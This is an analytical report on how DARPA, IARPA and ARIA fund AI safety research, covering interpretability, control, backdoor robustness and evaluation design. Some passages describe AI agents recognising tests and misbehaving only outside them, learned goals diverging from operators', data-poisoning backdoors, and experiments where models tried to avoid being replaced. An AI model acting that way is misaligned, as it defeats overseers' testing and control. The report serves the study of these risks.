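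An AI can also copy a person's values faithfully when those values are bad. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief has worse injuries than the other patient, and reports that the baseline AI treats the thief first for that reason. An AI aligned with a medic who cares strongly about blame should treat the other patient first. Yet the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. In a case like this, the aligned system would get the better match score even though the unaligned one would be closer to the law.

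Alignment is also only one consideration in deciding whether to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues for weighing an agent's values against its accuracy and its reach (the actions available to it). An algorithm with a surgeon's priorities would still be a poor delegate if it misjudged which patients were bleeding to death. ITM gave its algorithms the facts of each case and a limited set of choices, so it tested values while holding accuracy and reach mostly fixed. This is sensible for an experiment, but a field hospital would need evidence on all three before delegating decisions to an algorithm.

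### Does scoring ethics make delegation respectable?

A critic of ASIMOV could object that an ethics score makes it seem more legitimate to let machines decide whom to kill. Once a weapon has an official readiness score, officials may check only whether it passed and stop asking whether any machine should make that decision. This objection applies even if the test is good, and it is separate from the wider dispute over whether researchers should take military money.

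ITM concerns medical care, but it raises a similar worry about responsibility. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes that families may want the person responsible for a death to feel regret or to have done their best. The solicitation addresses this by keeping the commander accountable. But the commander would be accountable for a choice that nobody had reviewed, made by an algorithm that only approximately resembled the commander.

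DARPA argues in *ASIMOV* that autonomous systems will soon be everywhere, so the military needs a rigorous way to evaluate their ethics as well as their technical performance. If armed forces field autonomous weapons, somebody will judge them by some standard, and outsiders can challenge a published benchmark more easily than a contractor's private assurance. ASIMOV's measure of difficulty could even support restraint by identifying situations for which no existing system is ready.

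This is a good argument for testing weapons that will exist anyway, but a weaker one for delegation, because the military that pays for the tests also helps decide how common the weapons become. Whether ASIMOV restrains anyone will depend on what happens to weapons that fail its tests, and DARPA, as a research agency, can't stop a military service from fielding them.

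## How are the agencies choosing research problems for frontier AI?

AI Forge, DARPA's 2026 program on frontier models, began with a sentence in a White House policy paper, whereas most of the DARPA programs described so far began with a program manager's idea. DARPA shares control of AI Forge with two civilian agencies, and AI companies helped choose its research problems. IARPA has meanwhile moved toward technology that is nearly ready to use, and in July 2026 it opened an online marketplace where suppliers can offer such technology.

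### One sentence in the AI Action Plan

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told DARPA to launch a technology program on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It said experts know roughly how large language models work but often can't say why a model gave a particular answer. According to Breaking Defense, the White House considered this unpredictability a problem for defence and other uses where lives are at stake.

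The sentence specified the subject, the lead agency and the partners, which a DARPA manager would normally have had to propose and defend. It did not specify what researchers should try to achieve or how to judge whether they had succeeded.

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to fill the first of these gaps. Eight frontier AI companies attended, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. *AI Forge*, the report DARPA published in June, sets out 15 research challenges, five for each of the three subjects. DARPA describes them as a consensus of the workshop, although it also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. The report doesn't name the companies or mention any universities at the workshop, though universities will do the research.

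DARPA argues that these problems are underfunded because solving them brings companies no immediate profit. This is only partly convincing, since companies have strong commercial reasons to stop customers' agents from misbehaving, and Anthropic was publishing research on detecting hidden behaviour in models two years before the workshop. The argument is more convincing for needs that few customers share, such as having agents handle documents at several levels of secrecy without leaking any of them.

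Matthew Marge, who manages the program, argues instead in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) for supporting work that neither companies nor universities can easily do alone. He says companies have the largest models and the computing power, while universities do deep research and train the next generation of researchers.

### How a university wins a project

DARPA began by asking universities what they could do, in a request for information titled *AI Forge Program* (2026). Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, approved by a senior official, and had to rank the three subjects by interest. DARPA also asked whether the university had ever signed a subcontract containing government terms within 30 days of being selected. Nearly 130 universities replied in three weeks.

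GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, describes the next steps in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*:

1. Riverside Research, a nonprofit that administers the program, invites universities to apply.
2. Each university may submit one five-page proposal, on one challenge.
3. A governing council chooses which teams may present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
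5. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

In June DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle's rules capped each award at $1.5 million. If all 129 universities on the program's list applied and the council funded ten projects, about 8 percent would win.

CLARA, the DARPA program on combining machine learning with logic, began in the same year and shows how unusual these arrangements are:

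| | CLARA | AI Forge, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem | One program manager | Three agencies, after a workshop with companies and officials |
| Who selects the teams | DARPA | A governing council |
| Largest award | $2 million over two years | $1.5 million over one year |
| Computing | Teams pay for it out of the award | Cloud computing and model credits, on top of the award |
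| How the agency judges results | Six measures, with independent evaluators | A demonstration to the council |

The provision for computing removes one of CLARA's main limits, because a university team can ask for access to a large commercial model without spending its salary budget on it. There is no fixed ceiling on computing, but each team has to estimate and justify its needs.

The last row is more worrying because Riverside Research's published steps include no independent test team, and the council that chose a project will also watch its final demonstration. DARPA's driverless vehicle of the 1980s passed its public demonstrations with methods that did little for computer vision in general. The council could prevent a repeat by having outsiders test the results on models or tasks that the team has never seen. National laboratories and federally funded research centres have often done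 this testing for DARPA and IARPA. They can't join the university teams, so they would at least be free to do it here.

Choosing by council also changes who is responsible for a bad choice. In an ordinary DARPA program, the program manager is responsible, but in AI Forge the agencies set the questions and a committee picks the winners. Matheny, the former IARPA director, distrusted this kind of group decision. However, a council can include the officials who might eventually use the results. IARPA's forecasting market suffered badly because no such official owned it.

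### Which parts of a model cause its decisions?

The first challenge on the June list is causal interpretability. DARPA says many current methods show only that some feature of a model "mattered". It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how they will behave under stress, and whether the model's logic changes during use.

Suppose a language model reads reports about ships and recommends when to alert a commander. Researchers find a group of internal units that is active in 95 of every 100 alerts. The units might cause the alerts, or they might just respond to the word "port", which happens to appear in most alarming reports. One common way to find out is activation patching:

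1. The researchers give the model two nearly identical reports, one about a warship and one about a fishing boat. The model recommends an alert only for the warship.
2. They record the activity of the units in both cases.
3. They run the fishing boat report again, but replace the units' activity with the activity recorded for the warship.
4. If the model now recommends an alert, the units helped to cause the change. If it still doesn't, their activity alone was not enough.

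If switching the units off changes only four of the 100 alerts, the model can evidently make most of these decisions without them. The researchers still can't conclude that the units normally do nothing, because another part of the model may take over when the units are off. The researchers also have to repeat the test on many reports, since one mechanism may handle ships and another aircraft.

The heatmaps from DARPA's explainable AI program showed which parts of a picture affected a model's answer. The new challenge is about how the model uses that information, and DARPA wants operators to be able to predict and audit the model's behaviour. A fair test would be to have researchers write down how a mechanism will affect the model's answers to new reports before running the model. DARPA has not set such a test, and it gave none of the 15 challenges a numerical target. For GARD, its earlier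 program on attacks, DARPA specified the exact share of lost accuracy that a defence had to restore.

DARPA also has scientific discovery in mind. A model trained on scientific data may have learned something no scientist knows, and the same tools might help people extract it. This would be valuable, but a team with a year to work may have to choose between doing this and checking whether a military system is about to fail.

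Three of the other interpretability challenges deal with scale and agents. In one, researchers must trace, without seeing inside the model, a failure that appears only after a long series of actions. In another, they must automate explanations without producing what DARPA calls "fluent but unfaithful narratives". The explainable AI teams had shown the risk of such narratives when their fake heatmaps scored well for helpfulness.

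### Can a test predict what an agent will do in use?

In another challenge, DARPA asks for evaluations that predict how an AI agent will perform on a real mission. It says current benchmarks don't do this because they leave out much of the complexity of real operations, and because a capable agent may learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

DARPA wants testers to interfere with an agent's surroundings instead of only watching it work through a fixed set of tasks. For example, while an agent is planning fuel deliveries, testers might cut off its weather data or close a road. They could then see whether it notices, asks for help or carries on with a plan that no longer makes sense. Suppose one agent succeeds in 95 percent of ordinary tests but only 60 percent of disrupted ones, while another succeeds in 90 and 85 percent. The second is probably the better choice for a war,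 even though the first has the higher benchmark score.

DARPA also wants estimates of the risk of rare, catastrophic failures. These are hard to get by testing alone. If an agent fails in a share p of its tasks, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent's failure rate is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5 percent after about 3,000 tests. A clean record in 3,000 tests is therefore good evidence that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. But an agency that gives it 10,000 tasks a day could still face nearly ten failures daily. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

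This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the real tasks and that the agent behaves the same way in both. If the agent can tell tests from real tasks, passing 30,000 tests may show only that it behaves well when tested. DARPA therefore wants testers to try to provoke deception, and benchmarks that change before agents can learn them. It treats the test results as one part of an assurance case, alongside monitoring and limits on what the agent can do.

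Researchers in AIQ, DARPA's program on mathematical guarantees, try to predict a model's test results to within 5 percent. In the new challenge, researchers have to go further and predict behaviour outside the test. To check their predictions, they will need records of how agents performed in actual use, most of which belong to companies and government agencies. A university team can build a realistic simulation in a year, but without those records it can't show that the simulation predicts how agents behave in actual use.

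### Control, attacks and a choice already made

Predictive evaluation is listed under control. DARPA uses "control" to mean techniques that make AI systems reliably carry out human intentions, including ways to specify goals, prevent unintended behaviour and correct it quickly. The work covers a system's whole life, from training to use on missions, and DARPA wants it to help people stay in charge of more capable future systems.

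DARPA's research problems explicitly include the danger that a model's learned goals differ from what its operators want, a central worry in AI safety. This is a considerable change from 2021, when the leaders of the explainable AI program wrote that fears of an AI apocalypse were fading. Five years later, DARPA is telling researchers to design controls for agents that may not be trustworthy.

The challenges on adversarial robustness continue some of TrojAI's unfinished work on backdoors. DARPA now thinks nobody can guarantee, in all probability, that data collected from the whole internet is clean, and notes that a very small number of manipulated files can plant a backdoor. It wants limits on how much any suspicious part of the data can influence a model, and tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even if nobody finds the manipulated files. Another challenge concerns attackers who use AI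 to probe a system thousands of times a second, far faster than a human red team could.

One challenge is to secure systems that use continual learning, which means they keep learning from new data while in use. This also gives an enemy a way to corrupt them gradually. DARPA's position is that the military benefits outweigh the risks. A researcher who thinks some weapons shouldn't learn in the field could study the attacks, but DARPA isn't asking whether to leave continual learning out. Any list of research problems contains judgments like this one, though DARPA deserves some credit for stating it openly.

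### The second list

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. By late November the program's website had a new list with nine challenges and a fourth subject, assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* also refers to CAISI by its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

| Subject | First list, June 2026 | Second list |
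|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Five challenges: causes of decisions, failures after many steps, automated explanations, agents, and AI for scientific discovery | Two: predicting failures as they emerge, and establishing what caused them |
| Control | Five, covering a system's life from training to use | Three, one of them about AI that does research by itself |
| Adversarial robustness | Five: corrupted training data, adaptive attackers, groups of agents, continual learning, and benchmarks | Two: keeping a mission going against adaptive attackers, and keeping AI secure and available after an attack |
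| Assurance | Not a separate subject | Two: checking scientific results beyond human expertise, and justifying trust in a system as conditions change |

The first list consisted of technical problems, while the second consists mostly of things a commander would want to be able to do. Causal interpretability has become "causal accountability", which now falls under the question of whether people can detect a failure early enough to act. A team could perhaps meet that need with a good external monitor and learn little about the model's internal mechanisms. Corrupted training data and continual learning are no longer separate challenges, although either could fit under the broader new headings.

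Moving scientific discovery from interpretability to assurance makes sense, since checking whether an AI system's new chemistry theory is correct has little to do with explaining how the system arrived at it. The question of how to check such theories is also more urgent than most on the list, because AI systems are producing results that few people are qualified to check.

It makes sense to revise the challenges often because the field changes so quickly. GARD spent four years on images, sound and video while language models became the most important kind of AI. But an AI Forge project lasts 12 months, so the agencies will probably have replaced its challenge twice by the time it ends. Changing the challenges so often will also make it hard to measure progress from one cycle to the next. DARPA's speech researchers, by contrast, used one collection of recordings for five years, which gave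 them time to find out which methods worked.

The program has updated its list of problems faster than it has funded research. In late August its website showed 129 participating universities and no active projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first cycle as closed, but DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners by early December. In late November the site still listed 23 October as the date for publishing the next schedule. Negotiations may be going on in private, and delays of a few months are common in government contracting. But a delay matters more here than in a four-year program, because the problems are expected to be out of date after six months.

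### IARPA looks for finished technology

IARPA's own research on language models came before AI Forge. Its BENGAL program (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) paid teams to classify the ways language models could mislead intelligence analysts, and to find methods for detecting these faults or working safely despite them. An analyst who asks for a summary of 200 reports can't read them all to check for an invented detail or a missing source, so even an occasional error can make the summary unsafe to use.

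In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced ODNI 2.0, a plan to cut her office's staff by more than 40 percent. IARPA is part of that office, and it presents its Emerging Technology Accelerator as part of the plan. IARPA's *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (2025) invited possible applicants to the accelerator's first five programs. In it, the agency promised "lean, agile programs" that would turn emerging technology into working tools for intelligence agencies.

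These programs use AI to extract information from sources such as satellite images, circuit designs, trends in language and public videos. IARPA says it will rigorously assess how well the tools perform, so it should learn something about their reliability. But an accuracy score for a tool that works out where a video was filmed is a much narrower result than TrojAI's findings about backdoors, which apply to many kinds of model.

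In July 2026 IARPA also launched its Solutions Marketplace (IARPA, 2026). Companies, academics and individual developers can submit products and ideas online. IARPA assesses them, and intelligence agencies can browse the results and buy what they need through faster contracting procedures. IARPA now belongs to an office for economic security and emerging technology, which has spent the past year trying to give the intelligence agencies easier access to private companies' inventions.

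There is a good argument for this change. IARPA's forecasting tournament produced an excellent method that analysts hardly used, partly because no agency wanted the result when the research ended. A marketplace starts with products that somebody can buy, and it could keep several agencies from each paying for the same thing.

It is much less suited to problems that have no customers yet. When TrojAI began, few people had seen a backdoor attack outside a laboratory, so hardly anyone would have been selling a tested detector. IARPA had to pay for thousands of tampered models before it could measure whether detection worked. A supplier has little reason to pay for that when buyers haven't encountered the threat. IARPA is one of AI Forge's thirteen listed government sponsors, so it may support some of this research there, but a sponsor has less control than an agency running its own program.

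### Who gains a say?

AI companies have gained influence over AI Forge at several stages. They attended the workshop that produced the first list, and DARPA plans to include them in the forum that will "fund, guide, and manage" the projects. Company representatives may also read how the universities describe their own capabilities. On its program page, DARPA tells companies that taking part will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI.

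DARPA has good reasons to involve AI companies in choosing research problems. The companies know more than anyone else about how their newest models fail, and university researchers can't study those models properly without their help. If only officials and professors chose the problems, they might concentrate on weaknesses the companies had fixed a year earlier. The rules also require teams to share their results, preferably under a permissive open-source licence, so no single company can keep a useful method for itself.

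Companies could help design the tests that the government later uses to judge their products, which could cause trouble even if the companies act in good faith. Their staff will naturally suggest research problems they already understand, and may prefer research that makes a model easier to deploy over research that could show it isn't fit to deploy. DARPA hopes the program will speed up the adoption of AI by government agencies, so the officials involved may share that preference.

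Which companies take part also matters. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI systems on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon left out Anthropic because of a dispute over the company's safety restrictions on military use. The seven companies are not necessarily among the eight at the January workshop, and nothing public shows that the dispute affected AI Forge. But if the Pentagon chose its research partners in the same way, companies more willing to refuse military requests would have less influence over how the military tests AI.

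Outsiders can't currently check this because DARPA hasn't named the eight companies, and the program's website lists the sponsors but not the members of the governing council. DARPA could publish both lists with little effort. It could also require council members to recuse themselves when a proposed test would apply to their own employer's models, much as the NSF expects its reviewers to declare conflicts of interest.

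## What does this way of funding favour, and what does it leave out?

AI companies and government officials drew up AI Forge's first research challenges. A broader group has listed what AI safety research most needs, and that list is a useful check on what DARPA and IARPA have chosen to fund.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated those priorities. Its contributors work for AI companies, universities, government safety institutes and civil society groups. They sort the research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient to failures and misuse.

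### How much of the list the agencies cover

In this comparison, "good" means DARPA or IARPA has run at least one full program on the problem. "Thin" means the work is narrow or has just begun.

| Area | Research priority | Closest DARPA or IARPA work | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests that predict behaviour in real use | AIQ, SABER, AI Forge | Good, mostly since 2025 |
| Risk assessment | The risk of losing control of AI systems | AI Forge | Thin |
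| Risk assessment | Effects on jobs, mental health and children | None | None |
| Risk assessment | Safety practices inside AI companies | None | None |
| Development | Resistance to attack | GARD, TrojAI, SABER | Good |
| Development | Proofs and numerical guarantees | HACMS, PROVERS, CLARA, AIQ | Good |
| Development | Deciding how a system should behave when people disagree | ITM, ASIMOV | Thin |
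| Development | Understanding what happens inside a model | XAI, TrojAI, AI Forge | Thin |
| Development | Preventing misuse of openly released models | None | None |
| Control | Monitoring systems and stepping in | Assured Autonomy, AI Forge | Thin |
| Control | Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | AI Forge | Thin |
| Resilience | Finding and repairing software flaws | AI Cyber Challenge | Good |
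| Resilience | Identifying AI-generated media | Semantic Forensics | Good |
| Resilience | Reporting incidents and tracking companies' internal use of AI | None | None |

These grades are a judgment about subject matter. Nobody outside government can compare the spending, because IARPA's budget is secret. Classified work may also fill some of the gaps.

The table also makes the agencies look better than it should, because a "good" often means that they worked on the right problem in a different kind of system. The 2026 Singapore Consensus deals with general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. GARD, however, defended image, sound and video models, HACMS protected conventional software, and SABER deliberately leaves out generative AI.

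Some of the gaps are nobody's fault, since a military research agency would be an odd place to study how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. Research alone would not close every gap either. The contributors think developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods.

### Toward what a program can score in a few years

Critics could suspect the agencies of four biases. The first, and most plausible, is towards problems that yield scores quickly, because a program manager has to propose tests before getting any money and usually leaves within five years.

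Several items on the Singapore list don't fit this pattern. One is "gradual disempowerment", in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and political influence until people have little control left. No test in month 18 of a program could show that a team had prevented this. Another is working out the worst thing a system might do. Testers can report the worst behaviour they found, but the system may be capable of much worse.

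However, the agencies' idea of what counts as a threat probably did more than the need for a score to keep them from working on loss of control before 2026. Researchers elsewhere have developed tests for parts of that problem, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer or will resist being switched off, and a manager could have built an ordinary program around those tests. DARPA has also tried to score things that look far harder to measure, including, in its ASIMOV program, the ethical difficulty of a battlefield decision.

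### Toward outside attackers

Up to 2025, the record strongly suggests that the agencies preferred problems involving an adversary. GARD, TrojAI, HACMS and SABER all address deliberate attempts to make a system fail. Assured Autonomy and SAIL-ON studied unintended failures, but these were failures to perceive or adapt, such as a camera system misled by low sun. DARPA did not explicitly address systems that perceive correctly but pursue the wrong goal until AI Forge.

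This preference also affects how the agencies test. A held-out test assumes that the system will behave the same way inside the test and outside it, and that assumption is failing. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. The model's output identified the situation as a test so often that Apollo concluded the test results could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

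Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers who run 1,000 tests should expect to see one failure instead of ten, so they will underestimate the failure rate tenfold. Sealing the test files, as NIST did for TrojAI, doesn't prevent this, because the model still has to read the test.

### Toward a military user

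Widder, Gururaja and Suchman looked for military purposes in the Defense Department's calls for research. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), they collected 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023 and read a selection closely. Even calls for "basic research", which is supposedly done without a particular use in mind, steered applicants toward military ends. Applicants for one fellowship were asked for ambitious "blue sky" ideas, but the ideas had to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for research on laser sensing suggested that the technology could help aim artillery.

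Widder and colleagues chose which documents to analyse, so their examples don't show how common such steering is. A call for proposals also shows what officials hoped for, which may not be what researchers did. But the Defense Department supplies 42 percent of research funding at Carnegie Mellon University, where several of DARPA's AI projects took place, so officials' hopes must have some influence there.

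The public has gained most where it shares the military's problems. The AI Cyber Challenge repaired open-source software that hospitals, banks and armies all use, and anyone can download the seL4 kernel. Problems whose victims have no military role are where the public gains least. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites a Unicef figure that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. DARPA's media forensics tools might help to detect such images. The Consensus also prioritises models that cannot make them and safeguards that still work after someone modifies the model, but neither agency has a program on either.

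### Toward models that contractors can study

The fourth suspicion is that the agencies study models too small to matter. TrojAI's largest model had about nine billion parameters, CLARA's awards can't pay for anything close to a frontier model, and AIQ's solicitation named small open models.

Some of this had a good scientific reason. IARPA needed thousands of models with and without backdoors, and nobody could afford to train thousands of frontier models. Model size is also becoming less of an obstacle. On common benchmarks, the best openly available models are 3 to 12 months behind the closed ones, so a university team with enough computing power can study something close to the frontier. AI Forge offers that computing power.

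Computing credits don't give researchers access to what happens inside the companies, though. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else sees them, including to build new models and check the safety of others. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that this makes it harder for developers to tell whether their own oversight works. Outsiders can study the problem only with the companies' permission. The bias toward small models therefore comes partly from a lack of access, which a bigger budget would not fix.

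### Should the funder define the problem?

DARPA and IARPA normally define a problem before they invite proposals, so one official's blind spots can strongly affect what gets funded. The best evidence on this practice comes from the US Air Force's grants to small businesses. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of competition for these grants. In the conventional kind, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the open kind, introduced in 2018, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

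A simple comparison of winners and losers would mislead, because better firms win more often and would probably have done well anyway. The researchers got round this with a method called regression discontinuity:

1. Three evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential.
2. The Air Force ranked the proposals in each competition and funded as many as the budget allowed.
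3. The researchers compared firms near the cutoff. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser are likely to be similar, and no single evaluator could easily decide which side a firm landed on.
4. If winners then did better than losers, and the difference appeared abruptly at the cutoff, the award probably caused it.

The main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant before. The researchers followed them until early 2023.

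| Later result | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| A military contract outside the grant program | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | Up 12 points | No significant effect |
| A patent | Up 8.9 points | Slightly negative, on weak evidence |
| More grants from the same program | No effect | A large increase, on weak evidence |

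About one firm in six in the sample won a later military contract, so a rise of 11.4 percentage points is large. Award size can't explain it, since the first open awards were worth about $50,000, compared with $150,000 for conventional ones.

Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, so the applicants themselves may have made the difference. To test this, the researchers looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition and later to an open one, and found that winning an open award still helped them. They also found that winners of less narrowly worded conventional competitions went on to produce more and better patents.

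By the end of 2022, seven of the 11 federal agencies that give such grants had open competitions, and that year Congress required every part of the Defense Department that runs the program to hold them, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*.

The 11.4-point estimate has a wide margin of error, however, and Howell and colleagues warn against relying on its exact size. Their measure of military adoption tracks the firm, so it may count a later contract for something unrelated to the firm's grant. Rathje works for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid Defense Department employee for the study, although the design leaves little room for favouritism.

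DARPA programs also differ from both kinds of competition. A solicitation like CLARA's fixes the problem and the measures but lets teams choose their methods and propose their own test problems. The study supports allowing that freedom and writing fewer specifications. It is weaker evidence for letting applicants choose the subject, because it measured success by contracts, investment and patents, and firms do well on those measures when they already have something to sell. Howell and colleagues found larger effects among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry, which suggests that open competitions work best for technology with civilian buyers.

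Open calls could widen the range of methods, but someone still has to identify problems that have no customer yet, as was the case with backdoors when TrojAI began.

DARPA also funds some of the same organisations repeatedly. Kitware has worked on XAI, ITM, AIQ and SABER, and SRI has worked for DARPA since the 1960s. DARPA may be paying for their long experience. But the Air Force's repeat winners also had experience, and their awards led to more awards without any measurable benefit to the military.

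### Safeguarded AI, a program without a military customer

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors much the same freedom as DARPA gives its managers, but it has no armed service waiting for the results. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple designed and first led.

The original plan, from early 2024, was unusually ambitious. Ammann recalls its two aims in *Safeguarded AI*, an updated plan from May 2026. ARIA would show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which checks the AI's proposals before they take effect. ARIA (2024) divided the work into three areas and began with a £3.5 million funding call for the first.

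For an electricity grid, the idea works roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid, including uncertain quantities such as tomorrow's demand.
2. People specify what is acceptable, for example a limit on how much the AI may raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing.
3. An AI system designs a controller and supplies a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the controller meets the specification.
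4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. Checking is much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.
5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares the real grid with the model and can switch to a simpler backup controller.

The guarantee holds only if the model in step 1 resembles the real grid and the limit in step 2 is sensible. To address the second condition, ARIA funded social scientists to study how the people affected might agree on acceptable risks.

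ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning for step 3, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. None of them got the money. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that for a year each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would probably soon produce most of what he was about to pay for. He told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping immediately, the chief executive agreed, and ARIA put the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs instead.

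Later ARIA also cancelled the second round of physical applications, which might have included energy networks and clinical trials, and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped that developers might not release dangerous AI openly, but AI progress had proved that hope wrong. Ammann, who helped run the programme before succeeding Dalrymple as director, adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The current call, on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, is for teams to build security software with computer-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate red team attacks the results.

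The speed of this change is a good argument for giving one person control. But ARIA also gave up the part of the programme that was most distinctively about AI safety. The new tools can prove things about the software an AI system writes but can't establish what goals the system has. Ammann lists whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question.

The programme has ended up close to DARPA. ARIA cites HACMS as proof that the approach can work, and Kathleen Fisher, the first manager of HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple dropped the machine learning award before she took over, so her arrival can't explain that decision. A likelier explanation is that security software offers quick feedback and clear tests, which attract civilian funders as much as military ones. This suggests that this way of funding favours work that can be scored, whether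 the customer is civilian or military. A single programme is weak evidence, though, and this one runs until the end of 2027.

### What other funders pay for

Large DARPA programs are well funded by the standards of AI safety research. HACMS cost $80 million, and a typical unclassified IARPA program had about $10 million a year in 2016. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research in early 2025, it expected to spend about $40 million. Britain's AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project that summer with £15 million. Companies' spending is harder to count, because the same work often makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

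Funders differ more in the topics they support than in how much they spend. Companies can study the internals of their newest models, and some developers now use interpretability tools to help judge a model's alignment or to monitor it while it runs. Britain's institute tests the safeguards on commercial models. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that the institute found that developers' efforts have made these safeguards much harder to break, though skilled attackers can still get through. Philanthropies can support work on human extinction or hidden goals in AI models before any agency wants the results.

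DARPA and IARPA are better placed than philanthropies or companies to pay for large, independent tests. A philanthropy is unlikely to lend researchers a full-sized helicopter to hack, and a company has little reason to build thousands of models just to test other people's backdoor detectors. Some gaps in the agencies' coverage are less worrying because other funders support that work. Research on loss of control has other funders, so DARPA's late start did less harm than a reader might infer from the table.

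Other funders can't easily replace the agencies' money. A university group that turned down DARPA might find a philanthropy to fund its theory of deception, but would struggle to find one that would pay a government laboratory to test the theory for four years.

### The dispute over military influence

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) starts with the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped to found modern risk analysis. He argued that experts can estimate how likely a reactor is to kill people, but society has to decide how many deaths it will accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Engineers could then check a design against a limit that they had not chosen to suit it.

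Starr also noticed that people judge risk in two ways. A government counting only total losses would treat one person disabled for a year as equal to 365 people disabled for a day each. Most people think the first is far worse. Starr thought military organisations and autocratic governments lean too heavily on totals, while democracies judge risk in both ways.

No legislature has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own limits instead. They accuse these groups of citing a race with China and speculative threats to human existence to justify faster military adoption. They call the result "safety revisionism", in which terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" still sound reassuring but lose the strict meaning they had in engineering.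 They say this endangers the armed forces as well as civilians, because it puts insecure systems into defence networks, where an enemy can exploit them.

DARPA isn't these critics' main target, and some of its programs, such as HACMS and Assured Autonomy, came out of the older engineering tradition and are close to what they want. But the critics' recurring question, "How safe is safe enough?", exposes a weakness in DARPA's metrics. The targets in CLARA, GARD and SABER all compare one result with another, such as a new system's error rate with the best existing system's. A team could meet such a target with a system that still harms more people than the public would accept.

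Widder and colleagues make a sharper criticism. They describe a pattern in military research calls that they name "one small problem", in which officials praise a technology's progress, then mention a remaining flaw to justify another round of funding. Research on reliability fits this pattern well. If brittleness keeps AI off the battlefield, a researcher who fixes it helps put AI there, even if the work is unclassified and well intentioned. Good test results don't resolve this objection, because they make deployment more likely.

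Defenders of military funding can reply that armed forces are adopting AI anyway, and that an unreliable weapon is worse for soldiers and civilians than a reliable one. A computer scientist who refuses the money won't stop armed forces from buying AI. Defenders can also point to what the agencies have shared. IARPA published TrojAI's models along with a frank account of what failed, and a British civilian programme now builds on HACMS. Elected politicians can question DARPA and change its direction, which they can't easily do with a company's laboratory.

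Democratic control, however, produced the bias toward military users that critics now complain about. When Congress intervened most directly, with the Mansfield Amendment, it ordered the Defense Department to fund only research with a clear military purpose.

The critics' strongest arguments are about who chooses the problems and who sets the limits. They are less convincing when they treat loss of control as a pretext. The 2026 Singapore Consensus judges that current systems are not capable enough to escape human control, but it cites experiments in which models used their existing abilities to try to avoid being replaced. Those experiments are a reason to study loss of control, however lobbyists use the issue.

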